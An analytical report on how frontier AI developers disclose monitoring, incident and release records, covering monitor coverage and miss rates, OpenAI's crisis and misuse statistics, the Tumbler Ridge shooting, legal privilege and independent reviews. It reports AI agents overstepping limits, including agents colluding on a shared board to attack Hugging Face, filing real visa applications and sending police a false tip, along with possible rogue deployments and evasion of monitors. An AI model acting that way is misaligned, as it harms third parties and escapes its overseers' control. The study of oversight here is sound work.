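A fall in alerts can also mean that monitoring has improved. If the developer kept full coverage and halved the false-alarm rate, there would be about 580 alerts and still only 20 missed cases. An outside reader would see little difference between 580 alerts and 540.

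Which runs the developer stops monitoring also matters. Suppose it kept monitoring the half with the most access to sensitive systems, and that half contained 90 of the 100 harmful runs. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful runs it checks would then catch 72, and the developer would miss 28. Coverage figures are therefore more useful when the developer breaks them down by risk.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

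OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the best-documented one-off statistics. OpenAI estimated that, among users active in a given week, 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations that included explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, these shares come to 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people.

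Unlike most monitoring figures, the estimates have a clear denominator. They cover a single week, so the share of users affected at some point in a year could be much higher. Adding the three estimates together would double-count users who fall into more than one group.

OpenAI also gave each estimate as a share of messages, but its two suicide figures measure different things. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages, 0.05 per cent, also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

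The estimates are weakest in their treatment of errors. In a footnote, OpenAI says it must trade precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) against recall (the share of unsafe conversations that its system detects). In the worked example, precision was 7.4 per cent and recall was 80 per cent. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

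OpenAI doesn't give the precision or recall of its monitoring system. Because the conditions are so rare, small error rates can distort the estimates a lot. An estimate of 0.07 per cent is 70 users in every 100,000, so if the system wrongly flagged 35 in every 100,000, half of the estimate would be false alarms. Poor recall would make the estimate too low. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors before publishing, but it doesn't describe a correction.

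The same post reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of responses that fell short of what OpenAI wanted. The estimated reduction in real traffic was 65 per cent for conversations about severe mental health symptoms, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. A 65 per cent reduction could be a fall from 20 to 7 per cent or from 2 to 0.7 per cent, and the first would leave ten times as many bad responses.

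OpenAI did publish both the starting and final rates for its tests. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of responses that complied with its guidelines rose from 27 to 92 per cent. Failures fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent, compared with a reduction of 65 per cent in real traffic. The two reductions can differ because OpenAI chose hard test cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates in these tests do not represent average traffic.

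What counts as a failure is also partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

OpenAI warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these, because its methods will change. So a lower figure in a later year wouldn't by itself show that fewer users were in crisis.

### Misuse reports and totals

Misuse reports contain details that statistics leave out. The February 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. They also pointed to a much larger effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands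 of fake accounts. This case would look like a success in a count of refusals, but the refusal apparently did not prevent the campaign.

The quantities in these reports are vague. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026), a Reuters summary of the same edition, mentions "a cluster" of accounts that ran a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men and "several" others that posed as law firms. OpenAI thought the dating scam likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Descriptions like these show that OpenAI found an example of a kind of misuse, but not how common that misuse is or how much of it OpenAI finds. A longer report next year might mean that misuse had increased or that the company had hired more investigators.

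Anthropic publishes both case studies and totals. The Future of Life Institute's review of company practices up to late 2025 lists two Anthropic misuse reports from that year, which describe real attempts to exploit Claude models, how the company detected them and how it responded. Anthropic also publishes the numbers of accounts banned, appeals processed, reports made of child sexual abuse material and law enforcement requests received.

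A count of banned accounts is hard to interpret because one person can open many accounts, so a single spam operation could push the number up. Successful appeals can be used to estimate the minimum share of bans that were wrong. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts and 500 users appeal successfully. If the company granted those appeals correctly, at least 0.5 per cent of the bans were wrong. The true rate could be much higher, since many users who lose an account unfairly will open another instead of appealing.

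Coverage of the other developers was less complete. The Future of Life Institute listed one misuse report from Google, dated January 2025, and found none from Meta about its frontier models.

Large totals can look more precise than they are. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. This is not the number of offenders, since OpenAI explained in its child safety report for early 2025 that several reports may concern the same user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases.

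The figures on government requests for user data are easier to use. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* covers the second half of 2025 and gives both the requests the company received and the number in which it disclosed data:

- for data other than the content of conversations, it disclosed data in 146 of 224 cases (65 per cent);
- for content, it disclosed data in 62 of 75 cases (83 per cent);
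- for emergency requests, it disclosed data in one of ten.

The figures on government requests are clearer because governments send the requests to OpenAI, which doesn't have to detect anything, so there is no miss rate to estimate. Requests for content nearly doubled, to 146 in the first half of 2026. Without the number of users, a reader can't tell how much of the rise came from OpenAI's growth and how much from greater police interest.

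The EU's Digital Services Act helps with the sixth item on the list, a trend under a constant definition. Under the act, OpenAI reports its content moderation figures in a format that the European Commission prescribes. The fixed format makes years and companies easier to compare, but the figures cover only users in the EU.

### Agents inside the company

The figures that OpenAI has released about monitoring its own agents include the 30-minute alert target and the 15-minute detection in September 2026, both of which concern only speed. The target applies to a defined group of activities, but to judge how well the monitoring works, a reader would also need the number of runs in that group, the share of those runs that the monitors covered, and the share of planted violations that the monitors caught.

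Researchers have begun to specify what developers should disclose about this kind of work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both touch on internal use, but that neither specifies what information about it developers should disclose. The authors suggest disclosures about:

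- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- whether staff have tested if a model can consistently fool the monitors;
- how long agents typically work without a person steering them;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

The answer to the last question would be a percentage, so it already includes a denominator. If one company reported that experts reviewed 95 per cent of its changes and another reported 40 per cent, an outsider would learn something about the difference in oversight, but not about the quality of the reviews. Answers to the second question would be more informative if they included the number of attempts and how many the monitors caught. Outsiders could then calculate a miss rate for that test, though it might not apply to ordinary work.

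Charnock and colleagues accept that detailed disclosures could help competitors, or help people and misaligned models get around safeguards. They propose publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to auditors and regulators. Coverage, the share of agent runs that monitors examine, would suit this approach well. A developer could report that monitors examined more than 90 per cent of runs without revealing much about how the monitors work, and readers could compare that figure with the next year's.

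### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

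The public learned of the internal debate from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the newspaper's report, as relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, and management decided against it. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) relays the same report and covers the chief executive's later apology. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported on 21 February that OpenAI had confirmed the flag, the ban and the lack of a referral.

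People still dispute who recommended what. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes complaints by people who were at the school, who allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and wanted to alert the police, but the public relations and policy team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, had no part in the original decision and that the investigators do not report to him.

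Most of the records that might settle the dispute are not public. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI would not give the conversations to the province. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* adds that OpenAI shared them only with the federal police, after the shooting, and cited the shooter's privacy as a reason for not contacting the police earlier. By November there were 41 lawsuits. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all and that its lawyers are trying to block the release of thousands of messages.

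The events of June 2025 would look like a success in most monitoring figures, because the software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it. The plaintiffs dispute the decision that people made after the alert, which a monitor's miss rate doesn't cover. A reader would also need to know how often reviewers decide against a referral in cases that later turn out to be dangerous.

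OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it later missed Van Rootselaar's second account. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after her name became public. If it had not, OpenAI might never have known that its system had failed. Any count that includes only the misses a company happens to discover will be too low for the same reason.

In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The number of changed decisions would help measure the quality of the reviewers' decisions by showing how much they depended on the criteria in force at the time. One result is already known, because O'Leary wrote that under its newer criteria OpenAI would refer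 the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI has since said, in a post of 30 October 2026, that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline. Two hundred referrals would be one in ten accounts if reviewers had examined 2,000, but one in 1,000 if they had examined 200,000. The figure also doesn't show how many of the referrals the police found useful.

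Referrals would also be hard to compare with earlier periods because OpenAI has changed its criteria. O'Leary said the company had made them more flexible because a user may pose a danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If referrals have risen since 2025, the new criteria could account for much of the increase, even if users are no more violent than before.

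OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. To help readers interpret the referral figure, the company could also publish the number of accounts it flagged and reviewed, and apply both the old and the new criteria to the same three months of cases. If the new criteria led to 200 referrals and the old ones would have led to 120 (an invented figure), readers would know that 80 came from the change in criteria.

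## Judging the reasons for keeping records private

Developers cite safety, intellectual property, privacy and legal duties when they withhold records, and SB 53 allows redactions on similar grounds. Critics and researchers suspect that developers also want to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. They may be right, but outsiders can rarely prove a motive, and a company that hopes to avoid embarrassment may also have a sound security reason for the same redaction. It is more useful to ask what harm a disclosure would do and whether anything short of secrecy would prevent it.

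A developer has four main alternatives to secrecy: publishing a summary, publishing the record after a delay, publishing it with redactions, or showing it to a confidential reader, meaning an auditor, regulator or other outsider who agrees not to pass it on. If one of these would remove the harm of publishing the record in full, that harm is a reason to use the alternative, but not to keep the record from everyone. The table shows how far each alternative would remove each harm, and the reasoning follows.

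| Reason | Who gives it | Summary | Delay | Redaction | Confidential reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details that help attackers | Developers, SB 53 | Yes | Once the fault is fixed | Yes | Yes, if the reader is secure |
| Trade secrets and research plans | Developers, SB 53 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Privacy | Developers | Usually | No | Usually | Partly |
| Lawsuits and regulators | Lawyers; Anthropic in part | Little | Mostly, but it may take years | Little | No, and it may weaken legal protection |
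| Candour | Outside researchers | Probably | Partly | Partly | Probably |
| Reputation | Critics and researchers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cost | Researchers | No | Partly | No | Mostly |

### Details that help attackers

The strongest reason for secrecy is that published details can help people misuse a model. Someone could repeat a jailbreak by following a precise account of it, or use a list of what a monitor misses to decide what to try. The people harmed may have no connection with the company, and nobody can withdraw the information once it is public. AI models could also learn from it, since developers train them on text from the web.

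Security justifies less secrecy than it might seem to. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between the training methods that shape a model's behaviour and the safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing the training will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but describing a monitor might. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold a monitor's design, but a poor reason to withhold the share of activity it examines, the date of a sign-off or the fact that a colleague objected.

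Giving outsiders confidential access has also made safeguards stronger. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden requests. The testers found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to improve the filters. If the companies had shared these systems with no one, an attacker might have found the weaknesses first.

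Delaying publication works for a fault that the developer can repair, but not for a technique that succeeds against every current model, including those of other companies. In that case, the developer may never be able to publish more than a summary. The confidential reader must also be able to keep the records secret. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a proposal co-written by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists information security first among the qualities that a government recipient needs.

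### Trade secrets and research plans

A company that publishes research details may lose its lead, and it may also speed up the whole field, which would leave less time to make the next models safe. Anthropic gave both reasons for removing passages from METR's November findings. Charnock and colleagues add that figures on computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. If one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same.

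Publishing ratios avoids much of this problem. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. But Anthropic had already said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Readers can compare that percentage with figures for later weeks without competitors learning the budget from it. The comparison would be more informative if someone outside the company chose the weeks.

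Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying publication of information that even a ratio would give away. A developer could tell auditors and regulators at once whether an internal model is a variant of a public one, and tell everyone else a little later. The length of the delay matters a great deal because new models can follow quickly. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, and its system cards of 1 and 22 September came three weeks apart. If the company had published the evidence for the first of those releases after 90 days, outsiders would have read it at the end of November, when customers would already have been using a newer model for more than two months.

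Kolt and colleagues propose sharing different information with different readers. Only governments would receive details of training runs and planned uses. Evidence about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to any developer that contributed its own evidence, which gives companies a reason to take part. Kolt and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. For instance, an alignment technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. A developer that sorted its own records could classify a lot of safety evidence as commercial, so an outsider would have to check a sample of its choices.

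### Privacy of users and third parties

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their relatives and sometimes their crimes. The transcript of an agent that broke into another company's systems may contain data about people who have never used the model. Removing names isn't always enough to protect people, because a few details can identify someone in a small town. Delaying publication does little to protect someone who will still be identifiable next year.

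Publishing only totals solves most of the privacy problem. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis in a given week didn't identify anyone. To check how reviewers handled a particular case, someone bound to confidentiality can read the conversation, although some users would object to that too.

Privacy gives a company much less reason to withhold a record from the person it concerns than from strangers. Privacy law sometimes requires companies to inform that person. For example, all 50 American states make companies notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, according to the broadcaster CNA.

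A user's privacy also does not justify withholding records of the company's own conduct. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had reason to be careful with the shooter's conversations, which might mention other people. But the staff's arguments for and against calling the police are a separate record. If the company removed chat quotations and junior employees' names from that record, an outsider could still follow how managers reached the decision.

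### How an incident file becomes evidence

An incident report that is more useful to engineers may also put the company at greater legal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Those facts help prevent the next incident, but they also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what the company knew and when.

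In an American civil case, a file usually reaches the court like this:

1. After the incident, engineers save the logs, discuss the cause in messages and write a timeline. The company may also hire outside investigators.
2. Someone who suffered harm sues. During discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other, the plaintiff's lawyers ask for the file.
3. The company hands the documents over or claims that the law protects them.
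4. A judge decides, largely by asking why the company had each document written.
5. If the claim of protection fails, the plaintiff can use the document to argue that the company knew of a danger and did too little about it.

In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI is at the third step, contesting the release of messages.

American law offers two main protections, which *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains in the context of computer break-ins. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and can extend to a technical consultant whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare when they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A plaintiff can overcome this second protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no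 practical way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

Privilege doesn't extend to the facts inside a protected communication. If an agent's log shows that it entered a hospital's network at 2 a.m., the company can't hide that fact by sending the log to a lawyer. But the company may be able to protect a consultant's explanation of why the agent got in and what the company should have done differently.

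The hard cases are documents with more than one purpose. For example, a company investigates a break-in both to repair its systems and to find out whether it will lose in court. Judges look at who hired the investigators and when, who supervised and paid them, what the report contains and who received it.

Capital One, an American bank, lost such a dispute in 2020. A thief had taken the personal data of 100 million customers. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired a law firm, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report contained a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed, and recommended repairs. The law firm passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff. The court ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs. The bank had not shown that the report would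 have been substantially different if it had not expected a lawsuit, and it already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach.

Courts have continued to rule against companies that try to keep consultants' material about breaches private. *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider* (Greenwald, 2025) discusses 12 cases since 2015, and in nine of them the courts ordered companies to hand the material over. The companies that kept theirs private had set up two separate investigations, one to support the lawyers and the other to find and repair the source of the breach. Greenwald chose which cases to discuss, so these figures don't show how often a typical company would lose.

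Even running two investigations may not keep a report private. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, a court in the 2021 *Wengui* case refused to protect a report that a separate firm had written at a lawyer's request, because the company had used it for business purposes. Months later, in *Rutter's*, another court required that "identifiable" or "impending" litigation be the main reason for creating the document.

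If courts reason the same way about AI, developers will have trouble protecting most decision records. OpenAI's framework calls for a Capabilities Report whether or not anyone is likely to sue, so a judge could easily conclude that the company would have written it anyway. The same goes for a root-cause analysis that company policy requires. A lawyer's memo on whether a release would break the law would probably stay private.

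Summaries and redactions do little to reduce the risk from lawsuits. They keep a damaging sentence out of the newspapers, but a plaintiff can still ask for the full document. Delaying publication until the lawsuits are over removes most of the harm, though that may take years. Showing the file to an outside reviewer in confidence can make the company's legal position worse, because sharing a protected document with an outsider may waive the protection. This is a real drawback of independent review and part of the case for safe harbours.

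Keeping records private also carries legal risk. CNA explains that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against companies for deceptive practices. These could include concealing known weaknesses or making claims about safeguards that turn out to be wrong. A developer that publishes a confident safety claim but withholds an internal memo that contradicts it may face greater legal risk than one that publishes both.

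### What lawyers changed in cybersecurity investigations

The best evidence on how legal risk affects what people write comes from the same cybersecurity study. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who respond to attacks. Lawyers run much of the response. They coordinated it for more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, and the security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020.

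The interviews showed that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences. They limited direct contact between investigators and the client's staff, preferred investigators who did not know the client's network, and let few people inside the company see the conclusions. They routinely refused to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police. After the Capital One ruling, they increasingly told investigators not to write a final report, especially when the findings would have shown that the client's security was poor.

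So the companies with the most to learn may have kept the least detailed records. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these practices make it harder for a company to learn from an attack, for insurers to find out which defences work and for regulators to investigate. Law firms openly advise clients on how to word such reports. In *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, Morrison Foerster recommends that companies and their investigators think carefully about what they include, since courts are unlikely to protect a report that deals mainly with technical or business matters.

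Interviews can show that a practice exists and how people explain it, but not how often it happens or how many later break-ins it caused.

Some of this probably applies to AI. A developer that has had a serious incident may also hire outside experts and expect lawsuits, and its lawyers will know the same rulings. Its incentive to avoid written conclusions may even be stronger, because its own model may have done the damage, while a company with a data breach is usually the victim of an outside attacker.

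But software automatically records much of what an agent does, and privilege doesn't cover those facts. Lawyers could therefore limit the analysis of an AI incident more easily than the raw evidence. Some developers also volunteer information that a cautious lawyer might have advised them to withhold. According to Hoefer, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it was supposed to fill in a practice form. The public account doesn't show whether Anthropic was equally frank in its internal records.

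Schwarcz and colleagues found little evidence that worries about confidentiality had much effect on companies' security work before an attack. The law on documents from that stage is fairly clear, and most get no protection. One explanation is that lawyers change what people write mainly when a change might secure protection. Capabilities Reports and release recommendations resemble these pre-attack documents, so the study gives more reason to worry about the quality of incident files than about records of release decisions.

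### Does confidentiality produce franker records?

People who defend confidentiality argue that staff write less frankly when they expect outsiders to read their records. An engineer who would tell colleagues that a test was badly designed may write only that it "had limitations", or say nothing, if a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer might read the record. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's related worry that a company under pressure to publish may avoid examining its own practices closely so that it has nothing unfavourable to disclose. They also cite work by Homewood and others suggesting that confidential reviews can be more open and cooperative.

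On the other hand, confidentiality may only reduce the consequences of what people write. If nobody outside the company can see a dissent, managers can ignore it with little risk. Company leaders also have an interest in believing that secrecy helps their staff to be honest.

The cybersecurity study supports part of each argument. Fear of outside readers made records less detailed, as defenders of confidentiality would expect. But this happened during an effort to keep the records confidential, and it also kept useful findings from the client's own engineers. It is not clear that more secrecy of the same kind would have helped the engineers.

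Evidence from other industries is less direct. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that employees tend to do their jobs better when they expect an audit, but better performance isn't the same as franker writing. Kolt and colleagues point to long-standing reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and finance, and quote the view that reporting builds a norm of admitting mistakes. They present these industries as models but do not test whether confidentiality made people in them candid.

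Whether limited disclosure would ease staff's fears depends largely on what those fears are. If an engineer fears that a stranger will quote one careless sentence out of context, showing the memo only to an expert bound by confidentiality would remove most of that fear, as would publishing a summary and keeping the memo private. Changing who reads the memo won't help much if the engineer fears that the company will deservedly lose a lawsuit or that a manager will punish the author. Redacting names won't protect the author from the manager either, though it does protect the author from the public.

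The candour argument also depends on how many people already read the record. It is stronger for a memo that three people will see than for Anthropic's complete Risk Report, which the company shows to at least 200 employees. Contributors to that report know it could leak, so one more reader with a duty of confidentiality should change their behaviour very little.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a compromise in which the law would protect the material companies produce while responding to an attack, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but would require them to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. This is meant to let people write down their thinking while keeping the company responsible for what happened. An AI version might protect an engineer's first theory about why an agent escaped but require the company to hand over the logs, the timeline and the list of failed controls.

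An outside reviewer could test the candour argument, which holds that confidentiality produces frank records, by interviewing the staff who handled an incident and checking how many of the causes and objections they mentioned appeared in the written file. In an invented example where staff named ten problems, the argument would look sound if the file contained nine, but if it contained only three, the company would be keeping records private without getting the frankness meant to justify it. Repeating the test after the company began sharing its files would show whether outside readers had made the records worse.

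### What Anthropic told investors about incidents

A company that offers shares to the public has to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic did so in a filing called an S-1, which became public on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Some of the filing's safety passages describe events that had already happened. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic described a case it detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets and succeeded with a few. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic also cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example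 of the unintended results of AI autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

Many other warnings are conditional. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic telling investors that staff may discover some capabilities only after release, "potentially resulting in safety incidents". The company might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company could also face lawsuits over harm its models cause.

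Several of Anthropic's statements affect how far a safety report can be trusted. Wang and Soni report that in the September draft, Anthropic called models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the October version, the company warned that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". The company also wrote that misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine its safety research. These admissions are useful because a company preparing to sell shares has a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

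Lawyers also have a reason to list every imaginable danger, because having warned of a danger can help the company's defence if it occurs. A long list therefore doesn't show which risks Anthropic considers likely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that much of the document is boilerplate and that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The wording of the warnings is more informative than the document's length. Someone could ask to see the records behind "have been circumvented", because it states a fact, unlike "may fail".

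The larger limitation is that investors need different information from everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little on the risks to the rest of the public and calls for a second kind of prospectus. The passages the press quotes contain examples and warnings, but no incident counts, miss rates or accounts of how any particular release decision went. The visa applications, for example, probably cost shareholders nothing, but they matter a lot to anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic can keep an agent inside a test.

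The same limitation applies to a company's reports after it goes public. According to CNA, American securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The rule could exclude an incident in which an agent crosses a limit without affecting the company's finances. CNA adds that no general federal law requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they find in testing if it has not yet caused concrete harm.

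Fear of how investors will react is a weak reason for withholding safety records. The law already requires a company to tell shareholders about serious risks, and hiding those risks until after a share sale would probably expose it to worse legal claims than disclosing them would.

### Reputation and competition

No developer lists embarrassment among its reasons for a redaction. Critics infer it, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs do in allegations that OpenAI disputes.

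Developers can reasonably argue that reputation should count when they decide what to publish. If one company publishes its failures and a competitor stays silent, customers may move to the competitor, leaving the more honest company with less money and influence. Publishing can also unfairly make a company with good monitoring look worse. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year, and one detects 90 while the other detects 30. If both publish what they found, the company with the better monitoring appears three times as dangerous. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

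Uniform disclosure rules would help with the first problem, because a competitor could no longer gain by staying silent. To help with the second, each company could publish how often its monitors miss incidents in tests, alongside the number of real incidents.

Delaying or summarizing a disclosure reduces the harm to a developer but doesn't eliminate it. Charnock and colleagues concede this when discussing how companies use their internal models, writing that it may be impossible to fully relieve developers' concerns about disclosing uses that would harm their reputation. Summaries reduce the risk of public damage, but a regulator or reviewer who sees the details may still find them alarming. Charnock and colleagues repeat the point about weak safeguards and poor governance, and judge that the benefit of finding problems early outweighs the remaining harm.

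That judgement seems right, because the harm that no alternative can remove comes from readers learning something true. Suppose experts review few of the changes to a company's training process. If customers think less of the company when they learn this, the disclosure has worked as intended. A company can fairly complain when a figure misleads people, and the usual remedy is to publish more context.

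Delay can also damage a company's reputation. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster disclosure would not have prevented that part, but better monitoring might have.

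Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a developer can see its competitors' weak governance, it may argue that its own is good enough. Disclosure can also encourage better governance by letting a company show that its practices are the best in the industry. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether customers and regulators reward the leader.

### The cost of documenting changing evidence

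Evidence about a frontier model can change within days. OpenAI revised its judgement of Astra's cyber capabilities in less than four weeks. A long report on the first judgement would have been outdated almost immediately, and the people best able to write it were presumably busy with the tests.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle for the largest companies. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's calculation from its S-1. Experts' time is scarcer. Charnock and colleagues say that two of the benchmarks they want reported are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing infrastructure. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the staff and resources that reporting would require, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a process. After that, reports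 could reuse material that developers already prepare for system cards and the confidential summaries that state laws require.

Writing a summary or deciding what to redact takes time. Letting someone read the documents unedited and in confidence may be the alternative to secrecy that takes the least work. METR has worked with Anthropic in roughly this way, reading existing internal material and asking staff questions.

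To limit the work, Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's use of its internal models changes significantly. They also discuss a proposal by Delaney and others to match the length of each report to the increase in risk since the last one. A company would write a full analysis after a big jump in capability, but if little had changed, it could mostly just state that its earlier argument still holds. If significant changes are frequent, though, companies may rush their reports or do them badly. Short dated notes of what staff believed and why would take less effort than a polished report, and a reviewer could read them months later to see what the company knew when it made each decision.

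## Setting the terms of an independent review

A confidential review of records helps the public only if the reviewer sees enough to reach a sound conclusion and can publish it. The terms of the review largely determine both before it begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually agree these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees.

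Two reviews from 2026 are exceptions, because the reviewers published most of their terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally and whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security measures.

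Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the July break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on a shared message board, although the company meant to keep them isolated from each other, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

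| Term | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face review |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour, leaving out safeguards and remedies |
| Dates | 16 February to 16 March | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
| Data | Non-public information on capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
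| Models | Each company's most capable internal models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model in the incident |
| Time | A pilot that began in February | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Redaction | Each company could remove its own non-public information | OpenAI could remove non-public information, except the outline of the scope and terms |
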